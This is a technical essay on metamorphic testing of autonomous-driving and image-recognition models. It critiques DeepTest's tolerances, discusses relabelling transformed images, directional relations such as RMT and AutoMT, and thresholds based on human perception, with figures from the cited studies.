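With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and judged that in 130 cases the model's output was in fact safe. (The running text of their paper swaps the totals for rain and fog, but the tables agree with each other.)

| Type of change | Reported failures | Judged false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
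| Guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| All | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

The overall share of failures that were false alarms, 2.1 percent, is low mainly because fog produced so many failures, most of them from a single model. Without fog, the share is 5.1 percent. It is highest for the simple transformations, even though only these images went through the second filter. For Rambo, 8 of the 49 failures on simple transformations were false alarms. One of the published examples is a frame shifted by 50 pixels, which moves the road within the picture and so makes the old steering label doubtful.

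Tian and colleagues describe their check as "subjective and approximate" and say that all four of them reviewed the images and agreed. This is better than no check, and they deserve credit for publishing the false alarms, but the people who built the tool also decided when it was wrong. They give no rule for what counts as safe, and it is hard to tell from a still picture with an arrow drawn on it whether a car would stay in its lane. An outside panel might have found 130 false alarms, or several times as many.

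The failures are also less varied than the total suggests. The DeepTest paper describes choosing 1,000 seed images at random to compare transformations, but ARiSE-Lab's script for Chauffeur uses 1,000 consecutive frames, about a minute of driving. A model that misjudges one bend in fog will probably fail on dozens of neighbouring frames, and DeepTest will count each of them. A reviewer who accepts the first as a real failure will presumably accept the rest, so one doubtful decision can affect many entries in the table.

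More importantly, the check covered only the failures that DeepTest reported. A generous tolerance reduces false alarms by ignoring all but the largest deviations, and some of the ignored deviations will be real errors. To find out how many, someone would have to check a sample of the images that passed.

### What the second filter removes

The filter measures only how far the model's outputs have moved from the old labels. The outputs also move when the labels are still right but the model handles the change badly. In that case, DeepTest discards the transformation on which the model makes the most mistakes.

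Suppose a tester sets ε = 0.03 and brightens 1,000 frames on which the model was accurate. If brightening changes the output by 0.6 on 80 frames and has no effect on the others, the mean squared error rises by 80 × 0.6² / 1,000 = 0.029. This is below ε, so DeepTest can report all 80 failures. If a weaker model's output changes by 0.6 on 90 frames, the error rises by 0.032, which is above ε, so DeepTest reports none of the 90 failures.

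A model that makes the opposite mistake will also pass. If a shifted frame requires a new steering angle but the model keeps returning the old one, its measured error won't rise. The filter will therefore keep the transformation, and the relation will hold on every frame.

Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog, rain or the guided search, which together produced 95 percent of the failures (6,009 of 6,339). For fog and rain, they assume that the correct angle stays the same. The filter might have excluded fog, which raised Epoch's error from 0.10 to 0.18 in the retraining experiment, well over the limit of 0.03 if the filter works on the figures as printed. Excluding fog would have been a mistake if the labels were right, which again shows that a rise in error is poor evidence of a changed label.

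For the guided search, they explain that each image results from several transformations, so there is no single transformation to filter out. But these images most need a check, because the search puts each image it keeps back on a stack and alters it again. The changes can add up, as they can in fuzzers that compare a mutant only with its parent. ARiSE-Lab's script for Chauffeur allows rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 50 pixels in a single step.

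### The trade-off between false alarms and missed failures

Tian and colleagues know that a wide tolerance misses many real failures, but they reply that a narrow one would report many acceptable outputs as failures. They therefore let the tester choose a point in between by setting λ. They also say that specifying the correct behaviour for every image would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

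Some tolerance is reasonable, since even a human driver would not steer identically twice on the same road. When a tester brightens an image slightly, the old label is still about right, so it makes sense to check that the model's output falls within a range around it.

The argument doesn't work when the correct angle has moved. Suppose the correct steering angle for a shifted image is 10 degrees to the left of the old label. With a tolerance of 3.4 degrees, DeepTest flags a model that steers correctly as wrong and accepts one that ignores the shift. With a tolerance of 13.7 degrees, it accepts both, along with a model that steers 13 degrees to the right of the old label and is 23 degrees off. No choice of λ will fix this, because λ changes only the width of the accepted range, which is centred on the wrong angle. A tolerance can make up for small uncertainties in a label, but the tester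 must already know that the label is roughly correct.

### Tolerances in more recent tests

Recent driving tests have moved away from setting the tolerance as a multiple of the model's own error. *AutoMT* takes the median output across the frames of a test case, so that one odd frame does not determine the result. When the expected behaviour is a left or right turn, the steering must fall within a range for that direction. The range allows for the many acceptable angles but still rejects a model that turns the wrong way.

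*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets separate tolerances for the path the car should follow and the objects it should detect. A tester can then be strict about a missed pedestrian and lenient about a small difference in the path. The lane's direction and angle must stay the same when the generator adds snow or narrows the lane. The paper justifies its error limits by the similarity of the generated images to the originals, so the method still relies on the generator not to move the road.

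Simulators do not always produce the same result twice, so some testers rerun cases. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) presents CoCoMagic, a tool that tests driving systems in simulation and reports a divergence in behaviour above 0.2. The study reran each case over that threshold three times and took the median. Of 412 alarms, 53 (12.9 percent) fell below the threshold and were false by the study's definition. Across all the experiments, including those with other methods, the share was 13.9 percent.

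Rerunning a test takes little effort, and DeepTest's single-frame comparison has no equivalent check for intermittent failures. But CoCoMagic's 12.9 percent can't be compared with DeepTest's 2.1 percent, because CoCoMagic counts results that did not repeat as false alarms, while DeepTest counts outputs that people considered safe. Rerunning also doesn't reveal when a relation wrongly requires a car to behave the same way after a change, because a car that correctly behaves differently will violate it on every run.

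*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) deals with the same problem in another field. It classifies changes in a vision system's confidence and in the position it reports for an object as minor, small, moderate or large, and counts only moderate and large changes as violations. It recommends that experts in the application set the thresholds, with stricter ones where safety is at stake. For a steering model, an expert could start from the lane width and the car's speed and work out how large an error the car can make before it leaves the lane.

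## The view that the new correct answer must be worked out

DeepTest's tolerance fails on a shifted road image because the accepted range is still centred on the old steering angle. The obvious repair is to work out how the transformation changes the correct angle and centre the range on the new one. The tester then relies on an equivariance relation, in which the correct output changes in a known way when the input is transformed.

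Testers who work out the new correct answer can use transformations that a parameter bound would have to exclude, such as turning a 6 upside down or mirroring a road. They also avoid false alarms caused by judging a model against an outdated label. They don't have to recreate a human driver, a concern DeepTest raises, because an equivariance relation specifies only how the answer should change. A tester who mirrors a road doesn't need to know the correct steering angle, only that its direction reverses.

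### NVIDIA's relabelled images

People who train steering models were working out new labels for transformed images before DeepTest appeared. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at NVIDIA to steer from a single front camera. Recordings of careful driving seldom show a car recovering from a mistake, so a network trained only on them would slowly drift off the road.

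Bojarski and colleagues therefore mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further left or right. For other positions, and for a car not pointing along the road, a program warped the picture from the nearest camera. It chose the size of each shift and rotation at random, with twice the spread measured in human drivers. It gave each new picture a new label, which was the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction in two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, also describes pairing shifted images with steering that returns the car to the lane centre.

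DeepTest instead assumes that small shifts and rotations leave the steering angle about the same. But a shifted image might place the car too far to the right on a straight road and still carry the old label, "straight ahead". A network trained with that label would learn to stay off-centre, and a test based on it could count it as an error when a model steers back to the centre.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, NVIDIA's car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues did not train a second network on uncorrected labels, so we can't tell from this figure how much the correction helped. Still, a network probably could not learn to return to its lane from labels for continuing on its current course.

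Their simulator also doesn't need a single correct angle, because it accepts any steering that keeps the car near the lane centre. It feeds a recorded frame to the network, calculates where the network's steering would take the car, and warps the next frame to match. If the simulated car gets more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back. The score deducts six seconds for each intervention, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90 percent.

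### A camera half a metre to the right

A simple path-following formula, known as pure pursuit, shows how to correct a single label. The car aims for a point on the lane centre a fixed distance d ahead, and drives along the arc of a circle that leads to it. If the point lies a distance y to the side of the car's straight-ahead line, then

1/r = 2y / d²

δ = arctan(L / r)

where r is the radius of the arc, L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ is the angle of the front wheels.

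Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres is on a straight road, with a recorded steering angle of zero and a look-ahead distance of 15 metres. If the camera moves 0.5 metres to the right, and the picture is meant to show a car that far off-centre, the target is 0.5 metres to the left. The car must then follow a circle with 1/r = 2 × 0.5 / 15² ≈ 0.0044, or a radius of 225 metres, so the front wheels must turn δ = arctan(2.8 × 0.0044) ≈ 0.7 degrees to the left. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses a ratio of 14.4 degrees at the steering wheel for each degree at the front wheels. At that ratio, the driver would turn the steering wheel by about 10 degrees.

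Bojarski and colleagues use 1/r as the label, with left turns negative, so the label changes from 0 to −0.0044. On a gentle bend, the tester can also subtract 0.0044 from the recorded label, because the shift still adds 0.5 metres to y.

The size of the correction depends on the look-ahead distance. For the same image, it is 1.6 degrees at 10 metres and 0.4 degrees at 20 metres. The formula also ignores the car's direction on arrival. If the car followed the 15-metre arc to its end, it would cross the lane centre at an angle of nearly 4 degrees, whereas NVIDIA's labels require it to be pointing the right way again.

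The direction of the correction is much more certain than its size. A car that is too far right on a straight road should steer left. Under most readings of DeepTest's tolerance, a model could steer 0.7 degrees in either direction and pass. A test that only requires the steering to move left would fail a model whose steering moves right.

Producing the shifted image is harder than correcting its label. When a camera moves sideways, nearby things move further across the image than distant ones. On flat ground, with the camera 1.25 metres up, a shift of 0.5 metres moves a lane marking by 0.4 pixels for every row it lies below the horizon, so a marking 200 rows down moves by 80 pixels. Bojarski and colleagues approximate this by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. They note that this distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings, but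 did not find it a serious problem for training. In a test, however, a model might fail because a vehicle is distorted.

DeepTest's translation moves every pixel by the same amount, which looks more like a camera turning than a car changing position. The car should steer as before if only the camera has slipped on its mount, but it should steer back if the whole car has turned. Both events can produce the same image, so the tester has to decide which one the transformation represents before working out the correct answer.

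Changing the viewpoint also leaves gaps where no camera recorded anything, just as rotating a picture leaves its corners empty. A screenshot of NVIDIA's simulator shows such a gap in green. A model may fail because of the gap even if the corrected label is exactly right. A network trained on such pictures could also learn to steer by the gap's position instead of the lane's. Cropping removes gaps at the edges but also part of the road.

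### Mirrored roads, boxes and signs

Mirroring a picture leaves no gaps and needs no estimate of distance. If the camera is in the middle of the car, a bend to the left becomes an equally sharp bend to the right, so f_O(θ) = −θ in the notation of Zhang and colleagues. The tester needs no look-ahead distance and can apply the relation to the model's outputs for the two images without a human label.

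The positions of objects follow equally simple rules. An object detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object it finds and names the object's class. In a picture W pixels wide, a box that runs from x₁ to x₂ runs from W − x₂ to W − x₁ after mirroring. If the picture moves 20 pixels to the right, so does the box, although the edge of the frame may cut it off.

Rotation is less exact, because the new box must be upright. Suppose a round sign fits a box of 100 by 100 pixels. If a tester rotates that box by 45 degrees and draws an upright box around its corners, the result measures about 141 by 141 pixels. The rotated sign still fits a box of 100 by 100 pixels, so a detector's correct box will cover only half the area of the expected one, and a test that requires an overlap of more than half will report a failure. To avoid this, the tester needs the object's outline.

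For a classifier, the relation may depend on the class. Mirroring traffic signs, for example, has these effects:

| Original sign | Correct output after mirroring |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn right |
| Turn right | Turn left |
| No entry | No entry |
| Speed limit 50 | None, because the number is reversed |
| German roundabout sign | None in Germany, because the arrows now run clockwise |

The tester has to fill in such a table only once for each set of classes. A test generator can then skip the signs that have no correct output and use the rest. If it used the invariance relation instead, it would report a false alarm every time a model correctly recognised a mirrored left-turn sign.

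Lettering and traffic rules also limit the use of mirrored road images. In a mirrored image of a Californian street, the writing is backward and traffic keeps to the left. If the lane is marked, reversing the steering angle still keeps the car in its lane. On a narrow road without markings, the mirrored image shows the car on the left-hand side, where a model trained in California should perhaps move right, but the reversed steering angle would keep the car on the left.

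### Inserting, removing and hiding objects

A tester can also change what is in the picture. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) present MetaOD, which pastes an extra object, such as a bird, into a photograph. The correct list of objects should then be the old list plus the new object. MetaOD checks only that the rest of the list has stayed the same. It ignores what the detector returns for the pasted object, which may be hard to recognise if it is poorly blended.

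This works only if the new object doesn't hide an old one, so MetaOD rejects any position where they would overlap. It takes objects from other photographs, discards the smallest 90 percent, and picks one that resembles an object of the same class already in the scene. It then resizes the new object to match and places it nearby. In a trial with 14,850 images, placing objects near existing ones produced 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions.

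MetaOD tested eight detectors, including services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on a total of 292,206 images it had made, and reported failures on 38,345 of them (13.1 percent). In one street scene, a detector no longer found a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD added another vehicle. MetaOD compares the detector's output on the new image with its output on the original photograph, so a reported failure may mean that the detector wrongly reported a car in the original and no longer does. If the added object leaves the rest of the scene intact, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

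Wang and Su also retrained a detector on 900 of the failing images, which raised its average precision score from 9.3 to 10.5 on 100 test images. Adding 900 images that MetaOD had not selected for causing failures gave 8.6. But they reused the labels of the original photographs, which apparently left the pasted objects unlabelled. Training on images with missing labels teaches the detector to treat a clearly visible car as background. MetaOD could have supplied complete labels, since it has the class and position of each object it pastes.

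Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, tested whether a classifier relies on the object or on its surroundings. (This is a different Tian from the one behind DeepTest.) The classifier should still return "mouse" if the tester changes the desk around a computer mouse, but its result should change if the tester removes the mouse. Using 38 ways of altering the pictures, they found that more than 5.3 percent of the correct results from ten classifiers, and more than 8.5 percent of those from ten object detectors, relied on irrelevant features.

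Many of these alterations moved the object to a new background. A new background might introduce other features, so in a later version, *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (2021), the team filled either the object's box or everything outside it with plain black, grey or white. They reported a failure if at least two of the three colours violated the relation. They had tried software that fills a gap to match its surroundings, but it left parts of a pitcher visible.

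If a black rectangle covers the mouse in a picture of a desk, the classifier's list may not include a correct class for the picture. Tian, Ma and colleagues can still use the picture as a test, because they require the classifier either to return another class or to become less certain. They measure certainty as the gap between the classifier's highest confidence and the next highest. A classifier that becomes more certain of "mouse" after the mouse is covered was probably relying on the desk.

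Two graduate students checked whether the alterations behind a sample of the reported failures had worked. They had worked in 1,030 of 1,069 cases (96.4 percent) where the object was supposed to stay, but in only 419 of 654 (64.1 percent) where it was supposed to disappear. In 181 of the remaining cases, the picture contained several objects of the class and the dataset had marked only one, so others were still visible, such as sweets in a "confectionery" picture. In 32, the box missed part of the object, such as the upper half of a drilling platform.

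The relation was sensible in these cases, but the program had no information about what was in the picture. The students also checked only the alterations, so their check can't show that the classifier relied on the background in every remaining case. A mouse-shaped gap beside a keyboard, for example, is a fair clue to what was there.

### Relations that state a direction

If a tester adds a pedestrian to a road scene, the exact speed the car should now drive is hard to determine, but the car should not speed up. A directional relation is based on this kind of knowledge.

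Deng and colleagues built RMT, a tool that lets a tester write such rules in English. One such rule is that if a pedestrian appears beside the road, the car must cut its speed by 30 percent or more. As Deng and colleagues explain, RMT matches the nouns with a list of things found on roads and reduces the verb to one of three operations: add, remove or replace. It turns the second half of the sentence into an inequality:

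(x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ 30%

where x₁ and x₂ are the speeds that the model returns before and after the change. RMT then cuts a pedestrian out of another labelled picture and moves the figure sideways until its lower corner leaves the road.

They tried seven rules on three models, with 942 original images and 3,846 new ones. For a pedestrian at the roadside, the share of images that broke the rule depended on how much slowing it required:

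| Required drop in speed | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any drop | 55.3% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
| At least 10% | 96.8% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| At least 30% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |

(One of the paper's tables gives 86.47 percent for VGG16 in the first row, but another gives 46 failures in 532 images, which is 8.65 percent.)

VGG16 and ResNet101 usually slowed down, but by less than 10 percent. Whether that is enough depends on the pedestrian, the road and the car's speed. The traffic rule behind the test only requires drivers to slow down and prepare to stop. The 30 percent rule accounts for over a third of the failures in the study (1,540 of 4,439). As with DeepTest's λ, the tester can produce many or few failures by changing a threshold that has no clear basis.

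Accepting any drop in speed has the opposite weakness, because a model that slows from 50 to 49.9 kilometres an hour will pass. *MarMot* (2023), a paper on monitoring driving systems while they run, notes more generally that satisfying a relation does not guarantee correct behaviour. Epoch's failure rate of 55 percent is about what one would expect from a model that ignores the pedestrian and varies its output at random.

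Adding a second step makes a model less likely to pass by chance. RMT can add a pedestrian, then move it closer, and require the speed to fall both times. A model that produced the three speeds in random order would pass one time in six. On this test, the failure rates were 71 percent for Epoch, 34 percent for VGG16 and 22 percent for ResNet101.

Deng and colleagues also asked 64 people recruited online to rate VGG16's outputs from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), without telling them which outputs had broken a rule. Real failures should have received low ratings, but the median rating was 6 for most rules. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the failures are probably real errors, noting that the sample contained few of them. For the pedestrian rules, only 5.36 percent of the sampled cases were failures, perhaps three images. VGG16 almost always broke the 30 percent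 rule, so this low share fits the "any drop" rule instead, and the survey apparently left out the stricter one. The survey is too small to show that the failures were false alarms, but it doesn't support the claim that they were real.

### AutoMT and relations that are wrong

Writing relations by hand takes time, and a relation for a motorway may not suit a village street. *AutoMT* uses language models to write relations from official traffic rules, 38 from Germany and 72 from California. Each relation names a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected behaviour. Three language models propose versions, and a check selects the most consistent one. Another model then describes a recorded scene, and the system looks for a relation that fits it. Image-editing software makes the change, and a video model turns the edited picture into a short clip.

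Three experts in metamorphic testing compared the relations with the traffic rules, and 93.3 percent of their ratings for Germany and 94.4 percent for California were "agree" or "strongly agree". Their objections show how a plausible relation can be wrong. One relation required the car to slow down after a 50 km/h sign was added, but a car already travelling at 40 km/h has no reason to slow down. Another required the car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which would leave a waiting car standing at the junction. *AutoMT* avoids these errors by applying the first kind of relation only to cars above the limit and the second only to cars already moving.

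People make the same mistakes when they write relations by hand. One of Deng and colleagues' rules also requires the car to slow down for a speed limit sign. They attribute it to a Californian traffic rule, but the rule they quote is about yield signs, which do require drivers to slow down. One relation listed for CoCoMagic requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep the same steering when the tester adds other road users. But if one of them is where the car was about to swerve, the car should steer somewhere else.

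Even when a relation is sound, the test needs a usable image. *AutoMT* checks automatically that the road type has stayed the same, that the relation makes sense and that the requested change is visible. All three checks were passed by 40.7 percent of its German tests and 47.9 percent of its Californian ones. The main reason for failure was that the change did not show up properly. With the same editing tools, nine relations written by experts had a higher pass rate in Germany (50.4 percent) and a lower one in California (38.8 percent). Newer tools would presumably fail less often.

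Fifteen licensed drivers then rated the realism of 118 of the tests that had passed. The average rating was 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5, and 64.5 percent of the tests scored above neutral. Agreement between the drivers was only fair (a kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some objected that trees had vanished when the software added pedestrians, and others that a clip looked blurred and unnaturally smooth. One driver marked a scene down because pedestrians rarely appear in such a place, though the scene is still a fair test.

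The same drivers judged whether each model's speed or steering was reasonable after the change. They agreed with the relation in 66.2 percent of cases. The paper's false positive rate of 14.8 percent is a share of all cases. The relations reported failures in 44.1 percent of cases, so drivers found the model's behaviour reasonable in about a third of the reported failures. In one such case, a model kept its speed after the software added snow. How much a model must slow down to pass depends partly on the spread of predictions from the six models being tested.

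In another 19 percent of cases, the model satisfied the relation but drivers thought it had behaved badly. One model slowed down for an added red light but did not stop. The traffic rule requires drivers to stop before the crosswalk or junction, but the system's list of expected behaviours contains only slowing down, turning left, turning right and keeping the current speed. The language model had to translate "stop" as "slow down", so the driving model passed the test.

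## The view that human performance should set the limits

A car photographed through a frosted or poorly focused lens is still a car, so the image's correct class stays the same until nobody can see the car. Testers can find that point by asking people what they see in the images.

Hu and colleagues want vision systems to recognise a car through frost as people do. They therefore require that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either. The human-tolerated range is the range of change within which people do no measurably worse.

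Hu, Salay and colleagues started with invisible changes. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, they added a little noise to a street scene, and the object detector YOLOv4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light. They argue that an invisible change needs no further justification, because people can't respond to what they can't see. For each kind of visible change, testers have to show that people's answers stay the same.

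### Measuring visual change

Hu and colleagues set the limit on a quantity they call visual change (Δv), which ranges from 0 to 1. They compute it from two existing image-similarity scores.

The first is the visual signal-to-noise ratio, from Chandler and Hemami (2007), in *VSNR*. It estimates how strong a distortion must be before people can detect it in a given picture, and returns infinity if the distortion is too weak to see. The second is visual information fidelity, or VIF, from Sheikh and Bovik, in *Image Information and Visual Quality*. VIF uses a statistical model of photographs and of human vision to estimate how much information a person could extract from each picture:

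VIF = information in the changed image / information in the original

Visual change is then

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

The first line covers changes that are invisible or improve the picture, such as adding contrast to a dull photograph. If a person could still extract 16 percent of the original information from a frosted picture, its Δv would be 0.84.

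A limit on brightness or blur settings would be simpler, but the same setting affects different pictures differently. Some transformations also have several parameters, and the effect of one can depend on the others. With a limit on Δv, the tester picks parameter values at random, makes the image, computes its Δv, and uses the image only if Δv is within the limit. This lets the tester brighten a dark photograph more than a bright one.

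### The two requirements

Correctness-preservation requires a system to be right at least as often on changed images within the human-tolerated range as on the originals:

m(changed images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the share of images a classifier gets right, and t_c is the limit measured with people. The tester needs labels for the originals and assumes the changed images keep them.

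Prediction-preservation requires the system's answers to stay the same, whether or not they are right, so it needs no labels:

s(changed images with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(barely changed images)

Here s is the share of images for which the system gives the same answer before and after the change, and t_p is a second limit, based on how consistently people answer. The comparison is with barely changed images because a system compared with itself on the originals would always score 100 percent.

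Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet50, an image classifier, gets a third of the originals and a third of the copies right, so it satisfies correctness-preservation even though most of its answers are wrong. It keeps its answer on all three slightly brightened copies but on only five of the six copies overall, so it violates prediction-preservation.

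Prediction-preservation can also penalise an improvement. In the noisy street scene, YOLOv4 detected a car that it had missed in the original image. This change in output violates prediction-preservation, even though the new detection was correct.

### Car or not car

Hu and colleagues reviewed 50 transformations from two software collections. They kept the 45 that matched a hazard on a checklist for computer vision, such as an out-of-focus camera, and narrowed those to the 31 whose strength can vary continuously. They tested eight of the 31, each matching a different hazard.

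About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and answered "car" or "not car". For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 transformed images, and five judged each original. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the experiment produced 80,000 answers. A second experiment used four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller, blurrier pictures.

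To find a threshold, Hu and colleagues sorted the images by Δv and divided them into equal intervals. They smoothed the results and compared people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals, using a binomial test, which calculates how likely a difference is to arise by chance. The threshold t_c is the point where accuracy first drops significantly. They found t_p in the same way from the consistency of the answers. (The published formula selects the first interval with p ≥ 0.05, which looks like a slip, since a significant drop would normally have a p below 0.05.)

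A threshold found this way depends on the number of answers as well as on people's eyesight. If people get 95 percent of the originals right, their accuracy must fall to 90 percent before such a test detects a drop with 100 answers in an interval, and to 84 percent with 25 answers. A smaller experiment therefore tends to give a wider human-tolerated range, which sets a stricter requirement for the model.

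### The thresholds

| Transformation | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
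| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the running text of the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead of 0.87 for both.)

Most of these limits are very high. Defocus blur can remove an estimated 98 percent of the information in a photograph, based on VIF, before people become measurably worse at spotting cars.

The limits also differ between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Under JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding detail, people needed about 6 percent of the original information for ImageNet images and 40 percent for CIFAR-10 images. This makes sense because CIFAR-10 images are smaller and have less detail to lose.

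The contrast results are harder to explain. On ImageNet, people's answers became less consistent at 0.28, but their accuracy did not fall until 0.77. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell first. Nobody saw both versions of a photograph, so t_p compares different people's answers and partly reflects how much people disagree. It may therefore be a less reliable limit than t_c.

To check whether the thresholds would hold for other ImageNet pictures, Hu and colleagues drew two random samples, each with 60 percent of the images, and compared their curves with the curve for the full set. The confidence intervals overlapped for all eight transformations. This is only a mild test, because the full set contains both samples, and each sample shares at least a third of its images with the other. Using new photographs would have been a stronger test.

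### Checking ResNet50 and other models

For Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle to a picture, ResNet50 was right on 99.53 percent of the original images and 99.08 percent of the noisy ones within the human-tolerated range. The gap is 0.0045. Hu and colleagues estimated it from 200 random batches of 50 images, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. For 95 percent confidence that accuracy has not dropped, the gap plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less:

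0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

Since this is above zero, ResNet50 has not been shown to meet correctness-preservation. Hu and colleagues write that it doesn't satisfy the requirement, but a gap smaller than its standard deviation is weak evidence of a failure. For prediction-preservation, the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085, which is also above zero.

With a standard deviation of 0.0061, a model would pass only if it were one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 was within 0.47 points of a perfect score on the clean images, so it could not improve that much. Larger batches would reduce the standard deviation and make the test more informative.

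The method is also stricter with models than with people. It counts people's performance as unchanged unless a drop is statistically significant, but it passes a model only if the results show that there was no drop. Human accuracy could fall by several points without ending the human-tolerated range, while ResNet50's accuracy fell by less than half a point and the model did not pass.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95 percent confidence. The ImageNet models fell short by around half a percentage point or less, and in a few cases did slightly better than required. Some CIFAR-10 models fell short by much more. The accuracy of one, RLAT, dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed within a range where people did no measurably worse. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

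Hu and colleagues also compared their method with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two standard benchmarks that apply each transformation at five fixed strengths. For noise, frost and defocus blur, ImageNet-C covers only part of the range that people tolerate, so a model could do well on it and still fail on pictures that people find easy. For brightness, both benchmarks go beyond that range, so some reported errors may be on pictures that people also misread.

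The choice of images can change which model looks best. RLAT came first of seven models on the CIFAR-10-C images with JPEG compression but fifth on correctness-preservation in the paper's table, although the text puts it last. Among the ImageNet models, the differences are often a tenth of a percentage point, too small to show much about which is more reliable.

### Limits of the thresholds

VIF does not suit rotation or translation. It treats a change as a local loss of signal plus added noise, so, like a limit on pixel differences, it handles shifted objects poorly. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict Δv to changes such as blur, noise, brightness and colour.

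For rotation, a tester could use the same experiment but set the limit on the angle. Some of the data already exist. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes 85,120 answers from 90 people, including answers for rotated pictures. The tester would still have to look at each class separately. If people read an upside-down 6 as a 9, their answers count as errors against the old label, and those errors correctly show that the label has changed. But averaging over all ten digits would dilute those errors, because people still read upside-down 0s and 8s correctly.

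Blur and noise don't turn a car into another object, so people in the experiment mislabel cars because they can no longer recognize them. The thresholds for cars therefore mainly mark where images stop being valid, and a tester who uses them has to rule out a change of label in some other way.

A threshold is also an average over many photographs, so it can be wrong for any one of them. At the same Δv, a car that fills the frame may be obvious when a distant one is no longer visible. Hu and colleagues give an example of a blurred photograph with a Δv of 0.985, slightly beyond the limit of 0.98, in which they say people have no trouble recognising the car.

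They can reply that their requirements also concern averages, so a few unrecognisable images won't matter much when the test compares success rates over thousands. This is a good defence of the requirements, but if a tester wants to list individual failures or add them to the training data, someone still has to look at those images.

The thresholds also apply to only one task. A car is still a car if colour jitter turns it from red to green, but the same change to a traffic light changes the correct driving action. Even a small change in colour could matter for traffic lights, so the limit of 0.48 for spotting cars would be useless for that task.

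Hu and colleagues accept that a new task or kind of image needs a new experiment, but argue that this costs much less than labelling a training set. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to object detection by testing separately whether people can locate an object and whether they can name it once it is located. Testers can reuse both sets of answers for the related task of outlining objects, which can cut the experiment time by a third. The experiments covered only frost and brightness, according to *Human Experiment*, a supplement to that work. A steering model would need a different experiment, since a person can recognise a car in a frosted picture without knowing how sharply to turn.

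### From a threshold to a curve

A single threshold also doesn't show how accuracy varies on either side of it. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy over the whole range of Δv, from an unaltered image to one with no visual information left. Their Δv uses VIF alone. They collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 kinds of corruption, with 16 classes to choose from instead of two.

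They plot accuracy against Δv, fit a smooth curve that can only fall, and take the area under it:

R_a = ∫₀¹ s_a(v) dv

where s_a(v) is the accuracy at visual change v. Every degree of change gets equal weight, however many test images happen to fall there. In ImageNet-C, the images are bunched together: they cover 33 percent of the range for motion blur and 59 percent for brightness. The new test sets cover 97 and 100 percent.

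A second measure, the human-relative model robustness index, is the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the model's curve. It equals 1 if the model is at least as accurate as people at every value of Δv. For glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, a standard ResNet50 averaged 46.8 percent accuracy over the range and had an index of 0.57. These figures imply that people averaged about 82 percent. Retraining on images from the new test method raised the model's accuracy to 64.7 percent and its index to 0.77.

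None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But the best three models were more accurate than people with Gaussian noise once Δv passed 0.85.

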